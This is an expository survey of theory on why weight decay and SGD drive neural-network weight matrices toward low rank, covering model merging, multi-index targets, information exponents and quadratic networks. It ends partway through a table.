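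Among networks that fitted the training data perfectly, those trained with smaller batches had lower rank and higher test accuracy. Batch size also affects SGD in other ways, so this comparison does not show that lower rank caused the higher accuracy. Galanti and colleagues describe the effect of low rank on generalisation as marginal.

### Where the gradient and weight decay balance

Large batches call for a different argument. Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Rank Collapse*, start from a stationary point, where the gradient of the loss exactly cancels the pull of weight decay:

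λW = −∇L(W).

W then has the same rank as the gradient of the loss. If the training set contains K distinct input-label pairs, that rank is at most K, even with a full batch. If the pairs form K tight clusters, W is close to a matrix of rank K. For a smooth enough network and loss, the distance from W to that matrix is at most a constant times the average squared distance of the pairs from their cluster centres, divided by λ.

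This bound needs very tight clusters in high dimensions. For Gaussian clusters with variance σ² in every coordinate, the average squared distance to the cluster centre is about dσ², which grows with the input dimension d even when σ is fixed.

In a two-layer linear network with one output, the same balance gives W rank one for any data, because every example's update has the same column a. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori, 2025) proves this for linear networks of any depth. With several outputs, weight decay on both layers acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on their product, which can still favour low rank. In a ReLU network, the column p_i depends on which neurons are active on example i, so the sum of the updates need not have rank one.

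### A rank-two theorem and its assumption

Chen, Yi and Yang (2024), in *Towards Better Generalization*, claim a much stronger result for two-layer ReLU networks with biases, trained with squared error and weight decay: W ends up close to a matrix of rank at most two, or at most one if the weight decay strength λ is the same for all examples. The theorem assumes that, for some batch size B of at least two and smaller than the training set, the gradient of the penalised loss has Frobenius norm at most ε on every batch of that size. With constant λ, W is then within 2Bε/λ of the low-rank matrix.

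The proof compares two batches that differ in a single example. Both have gradients of at most ε, so swapping that example can hardly change the gradient. All examples therefore have nearly the same loss gradient, and each has a gradient of rank one. Since the average loss gradient nearly cancels λW, W is close to a rank-one matrix.

The assumption is much stronger than it looks. If ε = 0, every batch gradient is exactly zero, so all examples have the same loss gradient. The rows of example i's gradient are multiples of x_i, so if at least two inputs point along different lines, as they do in ordinary data, the shared gradient must be zero. W must then also be zero, and the network ignores its input. The same conclusion holds when the strength of weight decay varies between examples, which is the only case where the theorem allows rank two.

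Allowing ε to be positive does not help much. When two inputs are perpendicular, the squared distance between their gradients is the sum of the two squared norms, so if the gradients differ by at most 2Bε, neither can be longer than 2Bε. If every input has another one perpendicular to it, W has norm at most (2B + 1)ε/λ. The theorem places W within 2Bε/λ of a rank-one matrix, but W is almost as close to the zero matrix. More generally, if each input makes an angle of at least φ with the line through some other input, the theorem's bound on the distance is at least about sin φ times the largest norm that W can have. The bound is therefore informative only when the inputs are nearly parallel.

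Chen and colleagues measured the norms of the batch gradients to check their assumption. On MNIST, with 32,768 neurons and B = 64, most norms in the last pass through the data were below 50 and the largest was 92. Even for λ = 1, an ε of 92 gives a guaranteed distance of 11,776, which is far larger than the initial norm of W, about 256 under the initialisation they used.

Weight decay nevertheless had a large effect in the experiments. On a dataset of California house prices with eight input features, W had a stable rank close to 1 for λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, but was almost full rank for λ = 0.01 and below. On MNIST, the stable rank fell from about 600 to about 1 as λ rose from 0.00001 to 1.

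A simpler explanation is that the stable rank dropped because the initial weights faded. The house-price networks trained for 5,000 passes with B = 16 and a learning rate that started at 0.0001 and fell by 5% every 200 passes. Over the whole run, weight decay multiplies the initial weights by about e^(−32.5λ). This factor is 0.72 for λ = 0.01, 0.04 for λ = 0.1 and practically zero for λ = 1, so the stable rank dropped just where weight decay began to erase the initial weights. On MNIST with λ = 0.00001, the initial weights barely shrank, and a random matrix of that size has a stable rank of about 588.

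Once the initial weights are gone, the contribution of the data remains, and its stable rank depends on the inputs. Chen and colleagues scaled the MNIST pixels to run from −1 to 1, so most background pixels are −1 and all images share a large component. That shared component may partly explain a stable rank near one, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment of Frei and colleagues.

Chen and colleagues use the low-rank result to bound the generalisation gap at order √((m + d) log m log n / n), compared with √(md log m log n / n) for an unrestricted W.

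### Adding two networks together

Erasing the initial weights is useful in model merging, which combines separately trained networks by adding or averaging their weights. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori consider two two-layer ReLU networks without biases that share fixed output weights, a vector a of length at most one. Gradient descent with the logistic loss and weight decay trains their first-layer matrices, W and W′, on different tasks. The merged network's first-layer matrix is W + W′.

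For an input x from the first task, the first network computes Wx before the activation, and the merged network computes Wx + W′x. ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so the two networks' activations differ by at most ‖W′x‖. The merged network therefore works on the first task if ‖W′x‖ is small for that task's inputs.

To bound this response, suppose that x has a dot product of at most ε in absolute value with every training input of the second task. Each update to W′ is a combination of those training inputs, so one step of gradient descent adds at most ηε to ‖W′x‖, while weight decay multiplies the existing response by 1 − ηλ. After t steps,

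‖W′_t x‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)^t ‖W′_0 x‖ + (ε/λ)(1 − (1 − ηλ)^t).

The first term is the response of the random initial weights, which weight decay removes. The second comes from the overlap between the tasks and vanishes if their inputs are perpendicular. Neither term depends on whether training has converged.

The overlap must be very small for the bound to be useful. In the limit of long training, the second term is ε/λ, so with λ = 0.0001 a dot product of 0.01 allows the output to change by 100. Random unit vectors in d dimensions typically have dot products of order 1/√d, so d would have to be far more than 100 million to bring the second term below one at this λ. The bound is a worst case because it assumes that every example's loss gradient stays at its maximum size throughout training, whereas the gradients of the logistic loss shrink as the network fits its data.

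The experiments used exactly perpendicular tasks with 100 input dimensions and labels from a sine function of a random projection. The networks had two hidden layers, of 1,000 and 100 neurons, and trained for 100,000 steps with η = 1 and λ = 0.0001. With these settings, weight decay multiplies the initial weights by e^(−10), or about 0.00005. After long enough training, the merged network had nearly the same loss on each task as the network trained on that task alone. Merging failed when the two networks had learned different labels on overlapping inputs, and worked poorly when weight decay was too weak. With λ = 0.00001, for instance, the initial weights would shrink only to 37% of their original size. Tests on Fashion-MNIST gave similar results.

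Low rank matters here because W′ can map the first task's non-zero inputs to zero only if its rank is below the input dimension d. For perpendicular tasks, the rows of W and W′ come to lie in two perpendicular subspaces, so the two ranks can add up to at most d. Neither rank has to be small. Two matrices of rank 50 can share a 100-dimensional input space without interfering, even if all their non-zero singular values are equal. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori observed stable ranks far below the actual rank, but merging two-layer networks depends on which subspaces the rows lie in and does not require a few directions to dominate.

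If both networks start from the same W_0 and their tasks are perpendicular, adding their two changes to W_0 removes the interference even without weight decay. The merger is exact because the rows of each change are combinations of its own task's inputs. The merged matrix can have full rank, since only the changes need restricted row spaces.

Kuzborskij and Abbasi-Yadkori extended the result to deep ReLU networks, under further assumptions, in their 2025 preprint. They claim it only for two-layer ReLU networks and deep linear networks in the abstract of the version they presented at the AISTATS conference in 2026.

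### Collapse onto finitely many directions

Weight decay can also reduce the number of directions in which neurons point. Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) proved this for regression with squared error, in very wide ReLU networks whose sum over neurons is scaled by 1/m. Training uses noisy SGD, which adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight at every step, and applies weight decay of strength λ to both layers and the biases.

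Liang and colleagues build on an earlier result that describes the neurons of an infinitely wide network by a probability distribution. For bounded, smooth neurons, noisy SGD brings this distribution to a unique final state that does not depend on the initial weights. A neuron with weights (a, w, b) then has a probability density proportional to e^(−Ψ/τ), where τ is the noise level and

Ψ = (a/n) · [the sum of (f(x_i) − y_i) max(0, w·x_i + b) over the examples] + (λ/2)(a² + ‖w‖² + b²).

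The first part measures how the neuron changes the loss while the others stay fixed, and the second is its share of the penalty. As τ shrinks, the density concentrates where Ψ is smallest.

The next step is to group neurons by their active examples. Combine w and b into one vector z, and append a 1 to each input so that z·x_i stands for w·x_i + b. For all neurons that are active on the same set of examples, the first part of Ψ is λa(q·z), where q is the sum of (f(x_i) − y_i)x_i over the active examples, divided by λn. The best output weight is then a = −q·z, and it leaves

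Ψ = (λ/2)[‖z‖² − (q·z)²].

If q has length less than one, the bracket is positive for every non-zero z, and the neurons in this group shrink to zero as the noise vanishes. If the bracket were negative for some z in the group, lengthening z would lower Ψ without limit, and the neurons would grow forever. Weight decay rules this out in the limit by keeping their average squared norm bounded. Neurons can therefore remain non-zero only where the bracket is zero, meaning that the gain in fit balances the penalty.

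Few directions satisfy this balance. When q has length one, the bracket vanishes only along the line through q. When q is longer, the bracket is negative inside a round double cone, so the group's vectors z cannot lie inside it. These vectors form a region with flat sides, which can touch each half of the cone along at most one ray. Any such ray lies on the border between this region and a neighbouring group's.

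To count the groups, let P be the number of ways a hyperplane that passes through none of the training inputs can split them into two sets, including the split that leaves one set empty. Each split gives two groups, because the neuron can be active on either side. In one of these 2P groups, the neurons are active on no example, and none of them survive. Each of the other groups contributes at most one direction, counting rays on shared borders only once, so the vectors (w, b) end up along at most 2P − 1 directions. No two of these directions produce the same pattern of positive, zero and negative values of w·x_i + b on the training inputs.

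The bound holds for any fixed positive λ, although a larger λ makes the learned function flatter. The proof works with truncated, smoothed versions of ReLU and then removes the truncation and smoothing. It assumes that the distribution of neurons converges in a strong enough sense as the noise vanishes. This convergence has not been proved in general.

In one experiment, a network with 1,000 neurons trained for two million steps on nine points in two dimensions, with λ = 0.01 and no added Gaussian noise. The directions of the neurons with non-negligible weights formed a few clusters, none wider than about 0.045°. For nine points with no three on a line, P is 37 and the theorem allows up to 73 directions.

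### Why few directions need not mean low rank

Seventy-three directions may be few for an infinitely wide network, but two are enough to give W full rank in two dimensions. In higher dimensions the theorem allows far more. For n inputs in general position, a classical formula by Cover gives

P = C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d),

where C(n−1, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n − 1. The table compares the resulting bound on directions with the largest rank that W can have.

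| Training inputs n | Input dimension d | Bound on directions, 2P − 1 | Largest possible rank of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 73 | 2 |
| 100 | 2 | 9,901 | 2 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 100 |

Counting directions in this way can never give a useful bound on the rank. Weight decay already limits the rank to n by erasing the initial weights, while the bound from counting, 2P − 1, is at least 2n − 1 because any n distinct inputs allow at least n splits. The theorem allows W to have low rank but does not imply that it will.

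A neuron's direction includes its bias, so W can also have low rank while the neurons have several different directions. Liang and colleagues analyse the case of two opposite inputs, x_1 and −x_1, with equal labels. If x_1 has length one or more, the learned function can bend only along the hyperplanes x_1·x = 1 and x_1·x = −1. The weight vectors are then all multiples of x_1, so W has rank one.

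## Targets that depend on a few directions

When the labels come from a multi-index target, which depends on only k directions of the input, SGD with weight decay can bring W close to rank k, regardless of how many examples it has used. Mousavi-Hosseini, Park and colleagues proved this for standard normal inputs in *Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD* (2022). They showed that the part of W outside the principal subspace, the span of those k directions, shrinks.

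### How Stein's lemma splits the gradient

Let the label be y = g(u_1·x, …, u_k·x), possibly with noise independent of x, and let U be the k × d matrix with rows u_1, …, u_k. Training changes only W. The output weights keep their initial values, which are at most 1/m in size, and the biases stay at 1 or −1.

The argument starts from the population gradient, the average gradient over all possible inputs. For neuron j it is

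E[ℓ′ a_j σ′(w_j·x + b_j) x],

where ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output. Stein's lemma, a form of integration by parts, turns such averages into averages of derivatives. For a standard normal x and a sufficiently regular function h,

E[h(x) x] = E[∇h(x)].

Here h(x) is ℓ′ a_j σ′(w_j·x + b_j). It depends on x only through Wx, which determines the output, and Ux, which determines the label apart from noise. By the chain rule, its gradient is a combination of the rows of W and the rows of U. Collecting all neurons and adding weight decay gives

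(H(W) + λI)W + D(W)U,

where H(W) is an m × m matrix and D(W) is m × k. For half the squared error,

H(W) = E[ppᵀ] + E[(f(x) − y) diag(q)],

with p_j = a_j σ′(w_j·x + b_j) and q_j = a_j σ″(w_j·x + b_j).

The rows of D(W)U lie in the principal subspace. Now write W = W∥ + W⊥, where the rows of W∥ are the projections of the weight vectors onto that subspace. A step along the population gradient changes the other part by

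W⊥ ← [I − η(H(W) + λI)] W⊥.

### Why the outside part shrinks

W⊥ shrinks at every step if all the eigenvalues of H(W) + λI are positive and the step size is small enough. Any negative eigenvalues of H(W) must come from the term other than E[ppᵀ], which has none. If |σ″| ≤ 1, the negative eigenvalues of that other term have size at most E|f(x) − y|/m, because the output weights are at most 1/m. A weight decay of λ = λ̃/m therefore makes all the eigenvalues of H(W) + λI positive if the constant λ̃ is large enough.

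Suppose λ̃ is far enough above the required minimum to keep every eigenvalue of H(W) + λI above γ/m. Then, with step size η = mη̃, the norm of W⊥ falls at least as fast as (1 − η̃γ)^T over T steps. If η̃γ = 0.1, at most about 0.5% of the initial norm remains after 50 steps.

For ReLU, σ′ jumps at zero, so the average of σ″ is the probability density of w_j·x + b_j at zero. The proof bounds this density by 0.97/|b_j|, which gives the condition λ̃ ≥ γ + 0.97 for biases of 1 and −1. The normal density never exceeds 0.24/|b_j| at zero, so somewhat weaker weight decay would also work. If b_j were zero, the density would grow without limit as w_j shrinks.

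The argument needs weight decay, as the case of a linear network shows. In a linear network, H(W) = aaᵀ has a single nonzero eigenvalue, and the loss depends on the weights only through the sum a_1w_1 + … + a_mw_m. Without weight decay, the neurons can therefore keep any components outside the subspace, provided those components cancel in the sum. With any λ > 0, they decay.

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues saw the same difference in a ReLU network with 1,000 neurons and two-dimensional inputs, trained on a tanh function of one direction. With weight decay, the weight vectors converged to the line through that direction, but without it they stayed spread out away from the line.

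### Rates for online SGD

Online SGD takes each step on a new example, so its gradient is the population gradient plus noise. The theorem shows that, with high probability, ‖W⊥‖_F/√m is at most a constant times √(d/T) after T steps with a suitable decaying step size. Dividing by √m turns the Frobenius norm into a typical distance per neuron. The result covers smooth activations with squared error and bounded labels, and ReLU with losses of bounded slope.

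Averaging would give this rate. The step sizes make W roughly an average of the updates from all T examples. Outside the subspace, each update contains noise of length of order √d, and the average of T independent noise vectors of that length has length of order √(d/T). Galanti and colleagues' bound allows every recent example to add a direction, but here the examples' contributions outside the subspace mostly cancel.

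The bound on W⊥ also limits how much compressing W can raise the loss. W∥ has rank at most k, so the best rank-k approximation to W is at least as close to W as W∥ is. Replacing W by that approximation raises the expected loss, capped at a constant, by at most order √(d/T). The approximation can be computed without knowing the principal subspace.

For the same capped loss, the generalisation gap is of order √(kd/T), regardless of the network's width. The proof replaces W by W∥ and bounds the gap for all networks that depend on the input only through those k directions. The bound holds simultaneously for all bounded biases and all output weights with norm at most a constant times 1/√m, so it still applies if the biases and output weights are later trained on the same data.

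The table shows these rates for d = 1000 and k = 5, ignoring all constants and logarithms, which could change the values considerably. The last column shows √(md/T), the rate from counting every entry of W, for a network with m = 10,000 neurons.

| Examples T | Distance to the subspace, and cost of truncation | Generalisation gap | Rate from counting all entries of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 32 |
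| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 10 |
| 1 million | 0.03 | 0.07 | 3.2 |
| 10 million | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.0 |

At this width, the rank-5 approximation takes 55,000 numbers to store instead of 10 million.

The work also gives a learning guarantee for single-index targets f(u·x) plus noise, where f is monotone and f″ grows at most polynomially. The guarantee applies to ReLU networks trained with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. After SGD trains W, the procedure redraws the biases at random and trains the output weights on the same examples. The expected loss then exceeds the unavoidable loss from noise by at most order √(d/T) + 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors. The number of examples needed is therefore nearly linear in d, even when f is a polynomial of high degree p, whereas kernel methods that treat all directions alike need a number that grows as a power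 of d, with an exponent that increases with p.

However, this guarantee is weak evidence about rank, because all neurons start with the same weight vector, bias and output weight. They therefore receive identical updates, and W has rank one throughout training. The nontrivial result is that the shared weight vector turns towards u.

### How much the assumptions matter

This form of Stein's lemma needs normal inputs with equal variance in every direction. If the covariance matrix is Σ instead, the lemma becomes E[h(x) x] = ΣE[∇h(x)], and weight decay can pull W out of the principal subspace. This happens, for example, for a single linear neuron with output weight 1, target x_1 + x_2, and independent inputs with variances 1 and 4. For λ = 1, the penalised squared error is smallest at w = (0.5, 0.8), which does not point along (1, 1). Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues leave other input distributions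 to future work.

The weight decay also has a strong effect, even though λ = λ̃/m is small for large m, because the output weights make each neuron's gradient of order 1/m as well. For ReLU with a loss slope of at most 1, the gradient of the loss for one neuron has length at most 0.8/m. At a stationary point this gradient balances λw_j, so w_j has length at most 0.8/λ̃. With γ = 1, this bound is about 0.4, while the initial length is about 1. Larger γ brings W to the subspace faster but makes the network underfit.

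Fixing the output weights also matters because the possible negative eigenvalues of H(W) grow with the largest output weight. The decomposition of the gradient holds for any output weights, but if training both layers made them grow, the same λ might no longer be enough.

### Training the biases too

Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2025), in *A Derandomization Framework for Structure Discovery*, assumed that training ends at a local minimum instead of assuming strong weight decay. H(W) is also the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the biases, so if the biases are trained too, it has no negative eigenvalues at a local minimum. H(W) + λI is then positive definite for every λ > 0, and since the gradient is zero at the minimum, W⊥ must be zero.

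Training stops near a stationary point, not exactly at one, so the theorem uses an approximate version. At a ρ-approximate second-order stationary point, the gradient has norm at most ρ, and the second-derivative matrix has no eigenvalue below −√(Kρ). The constant K limits how fast the second derivatives change. The part of the gradient outside the subspace, (H(W) + λI)W⊥, has norm at least (λ − √(Kρ))‖W⊥‖_F, so

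‖W⊥‖_F ≤ ρ / (λ − √(Kρ)) whenever λ > √(Kρ).

(Tsikouras and colleagues write the penalty as λ‖W‖_F², so their λ is half the one used here.)

The theorem allows networks of any depth, with all parameters trained. It still assumes standard normal inputs and concerns the population loss. The network and the loss must be smooth, which excludes ReLU. A smooth approximation to ReLU is allowed, but K grows with the square of its sharpness.

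Freezing the biases can make a network fit the labels poorly when its weights lie in the target's principal subspace. For example, suppose every label is 1 and the network is a single neuron max(0, wx + b)³ with a one-dimensional input x. The target doesn't depend on x, so its principal subspace contains only zero. If b is frozen at 0, setting w = 0 makes the output 0, which is a poor fit, and only strong weight decay brings w close to 0. If b can train, the network can fit every label exactly with w = 0 and b = 1.

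Training can take longer when λ is smaller. The condition λ > √(Kρ) requires ρ to be below λ²/K, and gradient descent with occasional random perturbations needs up to order 1/ρ² steps to reach such a point. Reducing λ tenfold can therefore multiply the bound on the number of steps by 10,000.

Tsikouras and colleagues repeated the two-dimensional tanh experiment with a smoothed ReLU, trainable biases and λ = 0.00002 in the convention used here. After 10,000 steps with η = 1, the 1,000 neurons had converged to the target's line. Weight decay alone would have shrunk the initial weights by only 18%, so the loss gradient must have caused most of the convergence. The theorem may not cover this run, though. The algorithm added noise when the gradient norm fell below 10⁻⁶, and with ρ = 10⁻⁶ the condition on λ holds only if K is below 0.0004.

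### Near the subspace without learning the target

These theorems bound W⊥ but leave W∥ unrestricted. The zero matrix lies in every subspace, so W can satisfy the bounds by shrinking to zero, which makes the network output a constant. This network has a small generalisation gap and truncating W loses no accuracy, but it has learned nothing about the target.

*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) introduced the information exponent k*, which largely determines whether W∥ grows. For standard normal inputs, k* is the lowest degree of any polynomial that has average zero and correlates with the target. A monotone function of u·x has k* = 1 because it has a linear trend. The cubic z³ − 3z, with z = u·x, has k* = 3 because it is uncorrelated with every linear and quadratic polynomial.

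A random weight vector in d dimensions is almost perpendicular to the principal subspace: the cosine r of the angle between them is of order 1/√d for fixed k. With squared error, the target pulls the vector along the subspace with a strength of order r^(k*−1), while weight decay shrinks the vector's component in the subspace at a rate proportional to r. The decay is therefore stronger when k* is at least 3 and d is large.

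When k* ≥ 3 and the activation is smooth, W = 0 is a local minimum under the weight decay that the theorem for decaying step sizes requires. At W = 0, the gradient depends on the target only through E[yx], and the second derivatives only through E[y] and E[yxxᵀ]. When k* ≥ 3, these averages are the same as for labels independent of the input. SGD can therefore converge to the principal subspace while the weights shrink to zero.

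When k* = 2, whether zero is a local minimum can depend on the strength of the target. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues give an example with the target c(u·x)², a cosine-shaped activation, and λ̃ just above the smallest value that their result for the population gradient requires. Zero stops being a local minimum once c exceeds about 2.9, even though the required weight decay also increases with c.

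The information exponent also determines how many examples online SGD needs without weight decay. Each new example contributes a signal of order d^(−(k*−1)/2) along the target direction and noise of order 1. Over T examples, the signal adds up to T·d^(−(k*−1)/2), while the noise grows only as √T. The signal therefore dominates after about d^(k*−1) examples.

Ben Arous and colleagues proved thresholds of this kind for SGD that rescales its weight vector to length one after every step. Up to logarithmic factors, this algorithm needs order d examples when k* is 1 or 2 and order d^(k*−1) when k* is 3 or more. Once the vector has a clear correlation with the target direction, order d further examples are enough. For k* ≥ 2 in high dimensions, SGD therefore uses nearly all the data to reach that correlation.

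*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) proves a matching lower bound for ordinary SGD, without the rescaling. The bound applies to single-index targets and two-layer networks whose width may grow polynomially with d. The networks are trained on the correlation loss, which falls as their outputs agree more with the labels. This loss stays close to its initial value until SGD has processed about d^max(k*−1, 1) examples. A similar theorem covers multi-index targets and deeper networks when d is much larger than the width and the gradients are well behaved.

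| Target, with z = u·x | Information exponent | Order of examples for online SGD, d = 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone function of z | 1 | 1,000 |
| z² | 2 | 7,000 |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 million |
| z² exp(−z²) | 4 | 1 billion |
| Product of tanh(u_i·x) over five perpendicular directions | 5 | 1 trillion |

The values again ignore constants, and those for exponents of 3 and above also ignore logarithms. For the last target, the earlier rates place W within about 0.03 of the principal subspace after a million examples, yet online SGD needs about a trillion examples to learn the target. The settings differ in weight decay and loss, but the results would be compatible even if they didn't, because the distance to the subspace measures the length of W⊥, while learning requires W∥ to be large enough to use.

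Targets with a low information exponent can also be slow to learn. The target sin(u·x) has k* = 1, but its linear trend is exponentially small in d when u has length √d. Barzilai and Shamir proved that, in this case, SGD on a two-layer network of polynomial width makes almost no progress in exp(d^(1/3)) steps. The convergence theorem of Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also applies to this target, so W can come close to the line through u without the network learning the sine.

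### Reusing examples and changing the loss

Much of this sample requirement comes from using each example only once and from the choice of loss. *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (Damian, Nichani and colleagues, 2023) reduced the number of examples needed for single-index targets from order d^(k*−1) to order d^(k*/2) by running online SGD on a smoothed loss. For k* = 4 and d = 1000, this is a reduction from about a billion examples to about a million.

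Transforming the labels can help even more. The generative exponent is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. For z³ − 3z it is 1, because cubing the label creates the linear trend that the second step in Moniri and Hassani's analysis picks up when it reuses a batch. *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) proves a separation between SGD that repeats data and one-pass SGD for single-index targets. According to *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024), the generative exponent can also determine how many samples SGD needs to train a two-layer network. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) describes a transition between the two exponents as the learning rate changes.

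In multi-index targets, knowing some directions can make others easier to find. An example is the target z_1 + z_1z_2, where z_1 and z_2 are the input's components along two perpendicular directions. The first direction can be found from the linear trend. Once z_1 is known, the second is easier to find because the target is linear in z_2. The hardest step determines how hard the whole target is to learn.

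Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025) made this precise in *The Generative Leap*. At each stage, they take the lowest-degree polynomial in the remaining directions that correlates with some function of the label and the directions already found. The generative leap exponent, q, is the largest degree needed at any stage. Order d^max(1, q/2) examples suffice to recover the principal subspace. They also proved that algorithms based on low-degree polynomials of the data, a common stand-in for efficient algorithms, need this many.

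The product of five tanh functions has q = 2, because its square correlates with the square of each z_i. About d examples are therefore enough for the algorithm of Damian, Lee and Bruna, compared with d⁴ for online SGD. With sign functions in place of tanh, the label is always 1 or −1, so transforming it adds no information and q = 5. The algorithm then needs on the order of d^2.5 examples, or about 30 million for d = 1000.

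### Which multi-index targets networks learn

These bounds are achieved by a spectral method, not by gradient descent on a network. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) notes that rigorous results for general multi-index targets are still scarce, with sums of single-index functions a notable exception. For one class of targets with perpendicular directions, *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* (2024) gives a bound for online SGD that is linear in d.

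*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) studies full-batch gradient descent on W with n proportional to d, so every step reuses every example. The paper divides the principal subspace into easy and hard directions. A direction is hard if knowing the label and the input's components along the easy directions does not change the expected value of the input's component along it. For a typical target that is symmetric in z_1 and z_2, the direction (1, 1) is easy and (1, −1) is hard.

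In a fixed number of steps, a two-layer network can begin to learn the easy directions, but its weights stay almost perpendicular to the hard ones, however large d is. If n/d exceeds a threshold, the loss surface then begins to curve downward along a direction that lies partly in the hard subspace. Gradient descent can follow this direction, but the number of steps it needs grows like log d. Montanari and Wang proved where this threshold lies. They support their claim that gradient descent then learns the hard directions with a heuristic argument and simulations.

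The threshold can be well above what the best known efficient algorithm needs. For the target z², the predicted threshold for a single neuron with the smooth activation GELU and the Huber loss is about n = 6d, and simulations with d from 1,000 to 4,000 agreed. The best known efficient algorithm needs n = 0.5d. In a run with d = 5,000 and 87,500 examples, the training loss fell while the test loss stayed near its initial value. The gap between them closed only later, when the neuron turned towards the target direction. This delayed improvement in test loss is called grokking.

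*Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a full learning guarantee. For polynomial targets of fixed degree, a two-layer network reaches vanishing test error with a number of examples almost linear in d. Training starts from tiny weights and runs gradient descent on W, then redraws the biases and trains the output weights on a second dataset.

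With tiny weights and an activation that is quadratic near zero, each step on W approximately multiplies every weight vector by the same matrix,

(1/n) · [ℓ_1 x_1x_1ᵀ + … + ℓ_n x_nx_nᵀ],

where ℓ_i is the derivative of the loss on example i at output zero. Its large eigenvalues belong to the principal subspace, and sampling noise produces the others, which are of order √(d/n). Repeated multiplication suppresses the noise. It also makes the strongest target direction outgrow the weaker ones, so training W for too long leaves all neurons pointing the same way.

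The guarantee therefore depends on stopping after the right number of steps. One of the test targets is proportional to z_1² + z_2²/2, whose two eigenvalues are in the ratio two to one. With d = 1000 and constants ignored, the theorem's condition requires about 570,000 examples for two steps on W, but about 4 million for one step or three steps.

The main restriction is that the matrix must reveal all k directions at once, which excludes targets whose later directions become visible only after the network has found earlier ones. Whether the matrix reveals the directions also depends on the loss. With squared error, the expected matrix is zero for a sum of fourth-degree Hermite polynomials, which have information exponent 4. The Huber loss makes the directions visible by limiting the influence of large labels.

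Early stopping also affects the measured rank of W. After two steps on the target z_1² + z_2²/2, the component of W along z_1 is about four times as large as the one along z_2. If the noise is negligible, the stable rank is about 1.06, and the second direction accounts for only 6% of the squared norm. Truncating W to rank one at this point would remove z_2 before the output weights could use it.

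## Targets with many directions: the whole spectrum of the weights

When a target depends on k directions, k is the natural rank for W. Many targets have no such k because they depend to some extent on every input direction, with importance falling gradually from one direction to the next. The number of directions W should contain then depends on the amount of data, the label noise and the weight decay. This dependence can be worked out in detail for networks with a squared activation.

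### How weight decay removes weak directions

Take σ(z) = z², fix all output weights at 1 and leave out the biases. Subtracting each neuron's average output over standard normal inputs, which is ‖w_j‖², gives the quadratic network

f(x) = [(w_1·x)² − ‖w_1‖²] + … + [(w_m·x)² − ‖w_m‖²] = xᵀSx − tr S, with S = WᵀW,

where tr S, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries of S. The eigenvalues of S are the squared singular values of W, so S and W have the same rank.

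The penalty from weight decay is proportional to

‖W‖_F² = tr(WᵀW) = tr S = ‖S‖_*,

where ‖S‖_* is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. The last step holds because S has no negative eigenvalues. Weight decay on W is therefore a nuclear-norm penalty on S, which favours low rank. If m is at least d, every symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues equals WᵀW for some W, and minimising the penalised squared error is a convex problem in S. Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *The Nuclear Route*, point out that the solution then no longer depends on the width, and that gradient descent on W has no local minima to get stuck in.

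A small example shows what the penalty does. For standard normal inputs, the expected squared error is 2‖S − T‖_F², where T is the target's matrix. Suppose T is diagonal with entries 4, 2, 0.5 and 0.1. If the loss is half the expected squared error plus (λ/2)‖W‖_F², each eigenvalue s of S minimises

(s − s*)² + (λ/2)s,

where s* is the corresponding entry of T. The minimum lies at s* − λ/4, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 4, the learned eigenvalues are 3, 1, 0 and 0. Weight decay has removed the two weak directions and reduced the two strong ones by the same amount.

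Gradient flow shows how this selection happens during training. A singular value w of W obeys

dw/dt = w(4s* − λ − 4w²).

A small w grows if s* is above λ/4 and decays to zero otherwise. A kernel method that uses the products of input coordinates as fixed features would penalise ‖S‖_F² instead, which multiplies all four eigenvalues by the same factor without removing any.

### A noisy target that uses every direction

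Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, studied a target whose matrix T has eigenvalues 1, 2^(−γ), 3^(−γ), …, d^(−γ) along random perpendicular directions. The inputs are standard normal, and each label includes noise of variance Δ. The exponent γ is above 1/2, which keeps the target's variance bounded as d grows. The results describe the S that minimises the penalised loss, not the path that training takes to it. (Defilippis and colleagues scale the weights and λ differently from the convention used here.)

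Learning from a limited number of noisy examples has the same effect as adding a random matrix to T. The learned eigenvalues are those of T + δZ, reduced by a cutoff c, with zero in place of any negative result. Z is a symmetric matrix of random normal entries whose eigenvalues fill the interval from −2 to 2. The noise level is

δ = √((Δ + E)d / (4n)),

where E is the network's own expected squared error, measured against the target without label noise. If weight decay is strong enough, c is λ/4, as in the diagonal example. If it is weaker, c also depends on the data.

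As with the first gradient step, a target direction produces an outlier only above a threshold. For direction i, the condition is that i^(−γ) exceeds δ. Once E is small compared with Δ, this holds for about the first

K = (4n / (Δd))^(1/(2γ))

directions. The noise itself forms a bulk that ends at 2δ, so a cutoff above 2δ removes it completely. The next table calls weight decay strong if λ/4 is above 2δ and weak if it is below. It gives the order of the error in each case, ignoring constants.

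| Weight decay | Range | Eigenvalues of S | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | λ > 4 | All zero | 1 |
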